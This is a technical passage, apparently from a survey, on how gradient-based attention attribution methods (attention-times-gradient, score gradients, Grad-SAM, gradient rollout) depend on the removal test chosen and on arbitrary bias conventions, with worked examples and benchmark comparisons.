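Suppose the next layer squares the head's output in the example, so $y = 1.1^2 = 1.21$. The slope there is 2.2, and the weight gradients become 4.4, 2.2 and −2.2. For the first token, attention-times-gradient predicts that zeroing the weight lowers $y$ by 2.2, which is more than the whole of $y$. The actual drop is 1.20, because the slope shrinks as the head's output falls. The masking formula predicts a drop of 1.98, and the actual drop is 1.17. Zeroing the second token's weight changes the head's output less, so the predicted drop of 0.66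 is closer to the actual drop of 0.57.

Real networks have a less obvious nonlinearity in layer normalisation, which divides a position's whole vector by a measure of its size. If removing something makes the vector shorter, the division makes everything that remains count for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this by removing whole attention heads. With $S$ and $S'$ for the size before and after, the logit of the correct word changes by

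$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'} \times (\text{change in the head's direct contribution})$$

when no later component reacts. Take a correct logit of 15 and a head that adds 0.2 to it. If removing the head shortens the vector enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit gains 0.30 from the rescaling and loses about 0.20 from the missing contribution. It ends up 0.1 higher, although the head was helping.

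Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed the output of a helpful last-layer head. They estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of "self-repair", the tendency of later parts of a network to make up for a removed part. A gradient taken through the normalisation includes this effect for small changes, but it doesn't measure how later neurons will respond to a large change.

Later layers can even reverse which of the two removals has the larger effect. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared the removals on the first token of the prompt in $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. This token behaves like a sink, in that it receives much attention and has a short value vector. Immediately after the attention step, masking disturbed the layer more than zeroing did (5.67 against 2.96 on average). The linear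 formulas predict this, since zeroing removes only a short vector while masking redistributes a large weight to other tokens.

In the robot's final actions, however, the median deviation was 0.036 after masking and 0.238 after zeroing. Zeroing also raised the number of successful simulated tasks from 107 to 140 out of 250, while masking raised it to 116. A repeat of the zeroing experiment gave a smaller gain, from 114 to 129. Masking may have changed the actions less because its output is closer to what later layers normally receive, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that explanation, and they studied only one trained model. Their local averages also exclude positions where the sink took practically all the attention, because dividing by $1 - a_j$ becomes unstable there.

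### A test favours the attribution that predicts it

If the choice of removal changes the answer, it also changes which attribution looks faithful. In the example, the score gradient would do better on a masking test, because it gets all three signs right and orders the tokens correctly by size. Attention-times-gradient gives the second token the wrong sign and ranks it above the third, but it would do better on a zeroing test.

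Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved a general version of this. They score an explanation by the average squared gap between the change it predicts in the model's output and the actual change, over whatever perturbations the tester chooses. The gradient scores best when the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, and the measured drop in output scores best when the tester sets one feature at a time to zero. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, add that a simple explanation that is accurate for one set of perturbations must fail on some other set, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying the perturbations.

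Under the linear assumption, the weight gradients exactly predict the effect of any change to the weights, including masking, as long as one adds up the contributions from all the tokens. Masking the second token changes the weights by +0.214, −0.3 and +0.086. Multiplying these by the gradients 2, 1 and −1 and adding the results gives the correct rise of 0.043. Weight attribution is tied to zeroing only because it uses $a_j g_j$ as each token's credit. One can compute both columns of removal effects from the weights and their gradients without running the model again.

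Other tests also favor some methods by design. One common test checks whether the credits add up to the output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that methods designed to have this property pass trivially. Attention-times-gradient passes in a linear head, but score gradients sum to zero, so they fail unless the output is zero. For whole circuits, the sets of components thought to carry out a task, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in how the other components were removed often led to very different faithfulness scores.

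The single-head formulas don't determine which method will do better on a full model, though. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) masked one token at a time in BERT and compared the effects with two attributions. One was AttnLRP, which passes credit back through the softmax, and the other was a variant that freezes attention and so skips the softmax. On short film-review sentences, the variant's correlation with the masking effects was 0.52, against 0.22 for AttnLRP, even though one might expect a masking test to favor AttnLRP.

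A second test on the same sentences deleted tokens cumulatively, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and measured the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP scored slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.79. Neither side of this comparison matches the one-head calculation, because masking a token in BERT removes it from every head in every layer, and AttnLRP departs from the plain gradient at several steps. Masking may also give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

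## Which parts of each attribution depend on arbitrary conventions?

Two networks with different parameters can compute the same function. If an attribution differs between them, part of it depends on how the network is written rather than on the function it computes. *Implementation invariance* is the requirement that functionally identical networks get identical explanations, and You et al. use a small example to show how AttnLRP violates it. In their example, a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors of each multiplication. The inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4).

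Gradients with respect to a network's inputs depend only on the function the network computes, but gradients with respect to something inside it can also depend on how that function is parameterized. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Doubling a head's queries and halving its keys therefore changes no prediction, but it halves the gradient on the query matrix and doubles the gradient on the key matrix. Kim rescaled the heads of ELECTRA, a text classifier, in this way, then removed the 15% of heads with the smallest parameter gradients from both the original and the rescaled model. The models had made identical predictions before pruning, but four of the 22 heads removed were different, and accuracy afterwards was 50.92% for one model and 94.84% for the other.

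This rescaling changes neither the score gradient nor the weight gradient, because it leaves every $z_j$ and $a_j$ the same. Doubling a head's values and halving its output matrix also leaves both gradients unchanged, because $v_j$ doubles and $u$ halves, so $g_j = u \cdot v_j$ stays the same.

### A constant added to every value

Add the same vector $c$ to all of a head's value vectors. Because the weights sum to one, the head's output becomes

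$$\sum_j a_j (v_j + c) = o + c$$

whatever the weights are. Many transformers add a learned constant, the output bias, after combining the heads. Subtracting the effect of $c$ from that bias cancels the change, and later layers then receive exactly what they received before, for every input. The weight gradients, however, all move by the same amount:

$$g_j \;\to\; g_j + u \cdot c$$

In the running example, choose $c$ so that $u \cdot c = 2$.

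| Token | $g_j$ before | $g_j$ after | $a_j g_j$ before | $a_j g_j$ after | Score gradient, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.03 |
| Third | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.42 |

The third token has changed from harmful to helpful, although the model's output for every text is unchanged. The mean gradient also rises by 2, from 1.1 to 3.1, so the differences $g_j - \bar g$ and the score gradients do not change.

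The reason is that a weight gradient describes raising one weight while the others stay fixed, so that the total exceeds one. If later layers are linear, the two changes to the model together add

$$(u \cdot c)\left(\sum_k a_k - 1\right)$$

to the output. This is zero for every attention pattern that a softmax can produce and nonzero for patterns whose total isn't one. The two versions of the model differ only on patterns that never occur in normal use, and the weight gradient depends on exactly those. Changing a score keeps the total at one, so the score gradient is the same in both.

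The zeroing experiment has the same defect. Zeroing the third token's weight raises the output by 0.2 in the original model and lowers it by 0.2 in the shifted one. Attention-times-gradient predicts both results correctly, but the results depend on the arbitrary zero point of the values. Masking the third token instead raises the output by 0.525 in both models.

Many models already contain such a constant, the value bias, which is a learned vector that a head adds to every token's value. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that this bias reaches the head's output unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that the output bias and the heads' value biases affect the model's predictions only through their sum, taken after the output matrix multiplies the value biases. Training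 data therefore cannot determine how that sum should be divided among the biases.

The value biases can also be substantial. When Namazifar and colleagues set them to zero without compensating elsewhere, the largest change in any entry of the final hidden vectors was between 1 and 10 in RoBERTa-base and between 0.1 and 1 in the other three language models they tested. These figures don't measure how much a given heat map would change. Estimating that requires comparing $u \cdot c$, where $c$ is the value bias, with the spread $\sigma$ of the weight gradients, which takes one extra dot product per head and position.

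Models without bias terms have no parameter that could absorb the shift, so the zero point is fixed. It still has no meaning, though, because the values can share a large common component, which adds a large common term to all the weight gradients at a position.

The problem is worse for methods that discard negative gradients. Grad-SAM, a heat-map method, sets every negative weight gradient to zero before multiplying by the weight. In the original example, this gives the three tokens 1.0, 0.3 and 0. After the shift of 2, it gives 2.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and nothing is discarded. After a shift of −1.5, the weight gradients are 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and only the first token keeps any credit, 0.25. So how the bias is split between two places in the model determines which tokens disappear from the map. One can undo a known shift in an unclipped map by subtracting a multiple of the attention weights,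 but clipping destroys the information needed to do this. Changing the clipping threshold from zero to another fixed number wouldn't help, because $u$ varies across heads, positions and inputs, so the same $c$ raises some gradients and lowers others.

One simple repair is to fold all value biases into the output bias before computing the map, so that two copies of a model that differ only in this split give the same map. Another is to use the replacement formula from the previous section, $a_j(g_j - u \cdot r)$, with a vector $r$ that shifts with the values, such as the head's average value over many texts. Adding $c$ to every value also adds it to $r$, so $c$ cancels. If $r$ is the head's own output $o$ at that position, the formula gives the score gradient, so the score gradient is attention-times-gradient with the head's current output as the zero point.

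### A constant added to every score

Scores also have an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the weights, the weight gradients or the score gradients. But score-times-gradient multiplies by $z_j$ itself, so the constant can change its attributions.

The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 result from scores of 0, −0.511 and −0.916, and equally from scores that are all higher by 1.

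| Token | Score gradient | Score | Score-times-gradient | Score plus 1 | Score-times-gradient after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Second | −0.03 | −0.511 | 0.015 | 0.489 | −0.015 |
| Third | −0.42 | −0.916 | 0.385 | 0.084 | −0.035 |
| Sum | 0 | | 0.400 | | 0.400 |

Before the shift, the third token receives nearly all the attribution, although its content is harmful. It does so because its score is low, and raising that score to zero would make the model's output worse. After the shift, the first token receives more than the total attribution, and the other two receive slightly negative attributions.

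Both columns give reasonable estimates of the effect of setting a score to zero, but this is a different change in each version. In the original version, the first token's score is already zero, so setting it to zero does nothing. In the shifted version, setting it to zero lowers the score by 1 and the output by 0.42, close to the estimate of 0.45.

Only the division of the total among the tokens is arbitrary. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the total, because the score gradients sum to zero. Whatever the constant, the total of 0.400 is the rate at which the output rises when one multiplies all the scores by a factor slightly above one, which concentrates the attention.

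The software alone can shift the scores. As Morrow explains, most implementations avoid numerical overflow by subtracting the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. If the raw scores are 1, 0.489 and 0.084, a researcher who records the scores before this subtraction gets the right-hand column of the table, and one who records them after it gets the left-hand column, from the same run.

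Another source is the key bias, a learned vector $b$ that some models add to every key. It changes the dot product of query and key to

$$\text{query} \cdot (\text{key}_j + b) = \text{query} \cdot \text{key}_j + \text{query} \cdot b$$

and the last term is the same for every token. Namazifar and colleagues replaced all the key biases in versions of the language model RoBERTa-large with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed the same to four decimal places, for instance 0.9644 on film-review sentences. Doing the same to the value biases lowered that figure to 0.4908. When Morrow trained a small language model, the gradient on the key bias was numerically zero, so the training signal gave no reason to prefer one key bias to another. Two copies of RoBERTa that differ only in their key biases would nevertheless get different score-times-gradient maps.

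This holds exactly only without rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Models usually add the key bias before this rotation, so the bias rotates too. It then contributes a different amount at each position and is part of what the model computes. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) writes out the resulting term in the difference between two tokens' scores.

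An experiment in kexue.fm's *The Magical Role of Bias* suggests that the effect can be large. It compared two rotary models trained on 512-token texts, one with query and key biases and one without. Their accuracies were almost equal at that length, but on 4,096-token texts the model with biases predicted 39.55% of tokens correctly and the other only 17.87%. A later note on the post warns that these results do not reproduce reliably. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* reports that Pythia, a family of open language models, has both biases and rotary encoding. In such a model, changing the key bias can change the attention weights, so it is more than a change of convention. Even with rotary encoding, the scores have no natural zero, because the softmax still ignores any constant added to them after the dot product.

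AttnLRP's softmax rule also multiplies by the raw score, so it has the same weakness. As with the values, one can subtract a reference, but the ranking of tokens can depend on which reference is used. With the attention-weighted average score as the reference, the three tokens in the example get 0.151, 0.005 and 0.243, so the third token ranks highest. With the plain average, they get 0.214, 0.001 and 0.185, so the first does. Both sets sum to 0.400, and shifting the scores changes neither. Anyone who reports score-times-gradient should therefore state the reference, though the score gradient alone doesn't need one.

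### The dispute over a classifier's final softmax

Researchers who explain image classifiers have a similar argument about the softmax at the end of the network, where they can differentiate either a class's logit or its probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) argues for the probability in most cases. It proves that adding the same input-dependent quantity $t$ to every class's logit leaves the probabilities and their gradients unchanged, because the softmax cancels $t$. But the gradient of every logit with respect to an input $x$ changes by $\partial t / \partial x$, which can be anything. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have completely different logit heat maps.

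Lerma and Lucas also argue from the training loss. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of the right class's probability is proportional to the gradient of the loss, so it captures the full effect of $x$ on the loss. Getting the same information from logits requires the gradients of all of them. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from gradients at a late layer of an image network. These methods may do better with logits when the network is so confident that the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes.

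Lerma and Lucas's *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters VGG19, a standard image classifier, by summing the activations in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer and adding 10 times that sum to every class's logit. The predictions stay the same. Grad-CAM maps computed from logits move to the top-left corner, whether the target is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from probabilities do not change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because no error signal reaches it. The test uses a deliberate alteration and a few hand-picked images, so it shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

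Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already made the same observation and asked why logit gradients usually look sensible despite this. They suggest that a classifier's logits also form an implicit model of what the images in each class look like. In their experiments, the gradient maps improved when training brought this implicit model closer to the real data and got worse when training moved it away. If they are right, logit gradients in ordinary networks are far from random, but the gradients partly reflect this implicit model and not only how the classifier tells classes apart.

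The plain gradient with respect to attention scores does not depend on an arbitrary convention, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the explained output unchanged. The gradient with respect to attention weights does depend on one, even though the weights come after the softmax. The classifier differs because its logit is the quantity being explained, so a shift changes the gradient. In both cases, the absolute level of anything entering a softmax is arbitrary. This affects score-times-gradient, and it would affect any attempt to explain a single attention score in isolation.

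The classifier argument also applies to $y$, which is usually a logit. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021, hereafter *Understanding Invariance*) notes that training does not push a classifier to relate the common shift of its logits to the image systematically. Suppose the logits of all answers contain a common term whose weight gradients for the three tokens are 0, 0 and 3. The weight gradients of $y$ change from 2, 1 and −1 to 2, 1 and 2, and the score gradients become 0.15, −0.21 and 0.06. The third token now looks helpful under both attributions, although the term has no effect on the probabilities, so choosing between weights and scores cannot fix the problem. Explaining the difference between two answers' logits does fix it, because the common term cancels. Unlike a probability, this difference does not flatten out when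 the model is confident.

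## How do attention-times-gradient heat maps work, and how well do they find important tokens?

Attention-times-gradient gives token $j$ the credit $a_j g_j$ in one head at one position. The usual version of BERT has 144 heads, and each has a row of weights for every position in the text. A heat map over the input therefore needs a rule for combining thousands of rows into one number per token. Published methods differ mainly in that rule and in how they handle negative gradients.

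### Ranking by weight, by gradient and by their product

In an early test in 2019, Serrano and Smith asked whether attention weights reveal what a text classifier relied on. They trained models to classify Yahoo Answers questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating. In these models, which were not transformers, an encoder mixed each word's vector with those of other words, an attention layer averaged the results, and a linear layer with a softmax picked the class. The encoder was either a recurrent network over the whole sequence or a convolution over close neighbours, though some models had no encoder. Some models attended to all the words at once, while others attended to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences.

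For each test document, they ranked the inputs to the last attention layer in four ways: at random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to that weight, and by the product of the weight and the gradient. They then removed inputs from the top of each ranking, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one, until the predicted class changed. A ranking that needed fewer removals was better at identifying the inputs that the decision depended on.

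The gradient clearly beat the weights in models with an encoder. In all 16 of them, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did, and in ten it did so for more than half of the test documents. The product of the two often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. In models without an encoder, the weights did about as well as the gradient or better, and the product still often needed the fewest removals.

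Even with the better rankings, a large share of the text often had to be removed to change the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions, so no small set of positions is decisive. Removing a single item also had little effect. In the sentence-level recurrent models, 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept the same decision both when the most attended sentence was removed and when a random one was.

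Because of the rescaling, this is a masking test. Since the layer after the attention is also linear up to the final softmax, the effect of removing one token on a logit is exactly that token's score gradient divided by $1 - a_j$. None of the four rankings uses this quantity, but the gradient ranking partly agrees with it. Subtracting $\bar g$ from every weight gradient doesn't change their order, so this ranking always puts tokens with positive score gradients ahead of tokens with negative ones. It leaves out only how much weight each token has.

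The product takes the weight into account but can give the wrong sign for the effect of masking a token, even the one it ranks highest. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and weight gradients of 1, 4 and 3. The products are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, but masking the first token would raise a linear output from 1.7 to 3.33. Such errors may be one reason the product did not always beat the plain gradient.

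### Keeping only the positive gradients

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, applied the product to BERT, with all its layers and heads. Write $a_{ij}^{lm}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives token $j$ in head $m$ of layer $l$, and $g_{ij}^{lm}$ for its gradient. With $L$ layers, $M$ heads per layer and $N$ positions, the credit for token $j$ is

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN} \sum_{l} \sum_{m} \sum_{i} a_{ij}^{lm} \max(g_{ij}^{lm}, 0)$$

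A token ranks highly if other positions attend to it and more attention to it would raise the logit of the correct class. Entries with a negative gradient count as zero.

They fine-tuned BERT on several classification tasks and ran two tests. In the retention test, they kept only the highest-ranked 20% of tokens (30% for IMDB), masked the rest, and measured BERT's F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. In the deletion test, they masked the top 20% instead and measured how far accuracy fell. They also ran both tests with parts of the formula left out.

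| Quantity averaged for each token | AG News, F1 on kept tokens | IMDB, F1 on kept tokens | AG News, accuracy lost | IMDB, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $a$ | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Gradient $g$ | 0.792 | 0.715 | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Positive gradient $\max(g, 0)$ | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.132 | 0.059 |
| Weight times gradient $a g$ | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.120 | 0.052 |
| Grad-SAM, $a \max(g, 0)$ | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.140 | 0.065 |

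With the full texts, the F1 was 0.942 on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, and 0.957 on IMDB. Grad-SAM's F1 was only slightly lower with most of the text hidden, at 0.921 and 0.949. Without the positive-only step, it fell to 0.778 and 0.743, below what the attention weights achieve alone.

The differences are much smaller in the deletion test, where the unclipped product did slightly better than the weights. Grad-SAM was not the best method in every comparison there either. On AG News, deleting tokens according to the attention of BERT's classification token, whose final vector BERT uses to choose the class, lowered accuracy by 0.177, compared with 0.140 for Grad-SAM.

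Barkan and colleagues say clipping helps because many weights are close to zero but have negative gradients, and together these entries suppress or even cancel the few large positive ones. This explains the second row of the table well, because there an entry counts in full however small its weight. It is less convincing for the product, where a near-zero weight also shrinks the entry. A weight of 0.001 with a gradient of −2 contributes −0.002, so it takes 500 such entries to cancel one with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 2. With a long text, there are enough heads and positions for this to happen, but Barkan and colleagues don't report how large these negative sums are.

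Splitting attention-times-gradient into a score gradient and a scaled attention map suggests another source of cancellation. Head A is the earlier example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weight gradients of 12, 11 and 9. Head B has the same weights, but its weight gradients are −9, −10 and −12.

| Token | Head A, $a g$ | Head B, $a g$ | Plain sum | Sum of positive entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
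| First | 6.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Second | 3.3 | −3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Third | 1.8 | −2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |

The score gradients are the same in both heads, but the mean gradient is 11.1 in head A and −9.9 in head B. The two copies of the attention map therefore nearly cancel in the plain sum, leaving mostly the score gradients. Clipping removes head B entirely and leaves roughly head A's attention map. Here it filters heads, keeping the attention maps of those that support the answer.

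This would explain why the unclipped product did worse than the raw weights in the retention test. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the positive gradient without the weights, which contains no copy of the attention map, did almost as well as Grad-SAM. The mean gradient also doesn't affect the ranking by unclipped gradients, since each position adds the same $\bar g$ to every token's total, yet clipping raised that ranking's F1 on AG News from 0.792 to 0.911.

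At most, the ablation supports a more general version of the original explanation. A token that raises the logit through some heads and lowers it through others can get no credit in a plain sum, and clipping prevents this. Possible sources of the negative entries include near-zero weights and heads with a negative mean gradient. Clipping has a drawback, however, because the arbitrary zero point of the values partly determines which gradients are negative.

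### Multiplying across layers

Grad-SAM adds up the layers as if the vector at each position still belonged to the word that started there. By the later layers, that vector also contains information from many other words. An older method, attention rollout, tries to trace this mixing. It averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the skip connection (which carries every vector past the attention unchanged), and multiplies the results. For two layers this gives

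$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$$

with one term for each route a token's information can take: past both layers, through one of them, or through both. But rollout uses only attention weights, so it gives the same map whichever class one wants to explain.

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, put gradients into this product. Their method passes relevance back from the chosen class to every attention matrix, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They rescale the relevance at skip connections and matrix products, where it would otherwise grow without limit or fail to add up. Then they multiply the relevance $R$ of each weight by its gradient $G$, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

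$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{M} \sum_m \left( G^{lm} \odot R^{lm} \right)^+$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The heat map is the classification token's row in the product of these matrices over all layers.

They tested it on a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They masked pixels in order of relevance in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When the most relevant pixels are masked first, accuracy should fall quickly, so a lower area is better. The method scored 17.0, against 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for the last layer's raw attention. When the least relevant pixels are masked first, a higher area is better, and the method scored 54.2, against 53.1 for rollout and 45.6 for raw attention.

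The gradient accounted for only part of this gain. Replacing it with attention weights gave areas of 18.2 and 52.9, still much better than raw attention. Using only the last layer, without multiplying across layers, gave 18.0 and 52.4.

Their later method, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), drops relevance propagation and uses the attention weights themselves. Each entry is then $a \max(g, 0)$, exactly as in Grad-SAM, because a weight is never negative. The map starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by

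$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

where $\bar A$ is now the average of these entries over the heads. On the same vision transformer, the areas were 17.3 and 54.6, one slightly worse than before and the other slightly better. Chefer and colleagues conclude that relevance propagation is unnecessary, which also saves a custom backward rule for every type of layer.

The later method also has rules for attention between two different sequences, such as a question and an image. The researchers tested it on DETR, a model that draws boxes around objects, by turning the heat maps into object outlines. The average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their earlier method, which they had to adapt because it had no rule for this kind of attention. They counted an outline as correct at an overlap of 0.2 rather than the usual 0.5.

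Multiplying across layers makes negative gradients harder to interpret. The gradient on a weight in an early layer already includes the effect of later layers, so multiplying it by their gradients counts that effect twice. If all entries are positive, this only distorts the sizes. But multiplying an entry of −0.2 by one of −0.3 gives +0.06, so a route with two harmful steps gets positive credit. Clipping avoids this sign error, although Chefer and colleagues present it only as a way to remove negative contributions.

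Some methods scale all the attention weights up together from zero to their actual values, and use the average of the gradients along the way instead of a single gradient. The weights sum to less than one until the last step, so almost all of these gradients come from attention patterns that a softmax cannot produce.

### Restoring the negative gradients

Clipping is now close to standard. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for large models that process images and text, follows Chefer and colleagues in keeping only the positive part of weight times gradient, and also uses it to set how much each head counts. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, suspect that clipping has partly become a habit. They compared three versions of the later Chefer method that differ only in the factor multiplying each attention weight: the positive gradient,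 the signed gradient, or the gradient's absolute value.

The absolute version highlighted every object from any class the model had learned, regardless of which class the researchers asked about, and ignored the background. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) recommends squared gradients when summing several explanations, because signed gradients can cancel and a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution. Squaring avoids the cancellation but discards the sign, which separated the classes in Cui and colleagues' work.

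The complete gradient worked well on images with two classes. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, with the zebra as the target, it gave the zebra positive credit and the elephant negative credit. The positive-only version often gave some positive credit to the wrong animal. On images with a single object, the complete gradient failed to pick out the object properly. Cui and colleagues consider this a likely reason others settled on positive gradients, since most test images show only one object.

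They say the failure occurs because lowering the target's logit moves attention towards the other 999 classes at once, in a direction nobody can interpret. But they differentiate only the target's logit, and its derivative does not include the other logits. The other classes could matter indirectly, through what the network learned in training, but the experiments do not test this.

Their remedy is to stitch a picture of another class, a zebra, onto the image. They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images with two sizes of vision transformer. When they masked the most relevant tokens first, the complete and positive-only versions performed about equally. When they masked the least relevant tokens first, the complete version did clearly better because it removed the zebra first, which even raised accuracy at the start. Since every test image contained a zebra, the result shows that signed maps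 are good at finding evidence for a competing class, but not that they are better on ordinary photographs.

The signed map can also show which parts of an object favour one class over another, such as snail over conch, without an extra picture. To do this, Cui and colleagues differentiate a contrast between the two classes' logits instead of a single logit. They divide the difference between the logits by the first logit but also allow the plain difference, which is safer because terms common to both logits cancel. They applied the method to a photograph of a bald eagle that ImageNet labels "kite", the bird of prey. The map showed the eagle's white head as evidence for "kite". When they looked through the training images, they found many bald eagles wrongly labelled "kite".

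### Comparisons with other heat maps

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, counts both Chefer papers as important steps beyond displaying attention weights, and their methods are now common baselines. In *CREG* (2026), a study of how models reason about the positions of objects in images, gradient-weighted rollout was among the strongest attribution methods tested, but other recent tests are less favourable.

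*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) drops the attention weights and averages only the positive gradients over heads and positions. It did better than Chefer's later method on a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. Masking the most relevant regions first gave an area under the curve of 14.0 against 17.7 (lower is better), and masking the least relevant first gave 52.3 against 49.3 (higher is better). *LeGrad* also did better on three larger models.

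*LeGrad* attributes the difference to the attention weights. In these models, a few background patches often receive a great deal of attention whatever the image shows. A map that multiplies by the weights contains a scaled copy of them, so it highlights those patches too. However, *LeGrad* also differentiates a separate prediction at each layer and adds the layers instead of multiplying them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the weights. Grad-SAM's ablation on BERT did isolate it, and keeping the weights helped slightly.

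The same group's *DEX-AR* (2026) compares heat maps on four models that give text answers to questions about images. One test replaces the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet pictures with an average colour and measures how much the model's probability for the correct answer falls. In the table, higher is better, and numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Raw attention | Attention-times-gradient | Later Chefer method | *DEX-AR* |
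|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.06 | 2.31 |
| BakLLaVA | 11.47 | 12.6 | 11.15 | 18.10 |
| Florence-2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| PaliGemma | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 2.71 |

Multiplying by the gradient made little difference here, and on LLaVA-1.5 it made the map worse. In a second set of pictures, the attention-times-gradient maps overlapped with the objects better than raw attention did on all four models (24.2% against 19.1% on LLaVA-1.5, for example). A map can therefore outline objects better without better identifying what the model used.

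*DEX-AR* itself uses the gradients without the attention weights. It counts a head only if the largest gradient on any image patch exceeds the largest on any text token, and weights the head by the difference. Both gradients come from the same row of attention, so subtracting them cancels the mean gradient, as in a score gradient. On LLaVA-1.5, choosing heads this way raised a signal-to-noise score from 1.64 to 3.64. The score compares, on a logarithmic scale, the credit inside the objects with the credit outside them.

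Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested several of these methods on a classifier for breast MRI scans. They removed image patches in order of importance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, so a lower score is better. When they painted the patches black, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead masked the patches inside the attention computation, the random order scored 0.512 and Grad-SAM scored 0.412. Gradient attention rollout, which combines gradients and attention across layers, scored 0.336, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the patch vectors rather than at the attention weights.

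Attention maps don't depend on the class, so Poolpol and colleagues also built class-independent versions of the gradient methods by using absolute gradients and averaging over all classes. Gradient attention rollout then scored 0.409, no better than plain last-layer attention at 0.407. They infer that part of the advantage of gradient methods comes from being given the class to explain. Grad-SAM scored slightly worse than last-layer attention even in its class-specific version. It also scored lower when they started from an empty image and restored the most important patches first, with 0.525 against 0.562 for last-layer attention (higher is better).

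The classifier was right only 57% of the time on 116 test scans, and many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the exact order of the methods may not carry over to other models. The effect of the removal method is harder to dismiss. Most of the image studies above, including those behind *LeGrad* and both Chefer methods' ImageNet scores, altered pixels rather than masking tokens inside the attention. The studies compare attention-times-gradient with raw attention and with other heat maps, but none ranked tokens by score gradients, so they don't show whether differentiating at the scores would have done better.

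## Where do the two choices disagree when one token takes nearly all the attention?

The two attributions differ most in a saturated head. In the running example, the weight gradients are 2, 1 and −1. If the head puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others, the attention-weighted mean gradient is 1.96, and so is the output if the later layers are linear.

| Token | Weight | Weight gradient | Attention-times-gradient | Score gradient | Loss from masking |
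|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.039 | 1.96 |
| Second | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Third | 0.01 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.030 | −0.030 |

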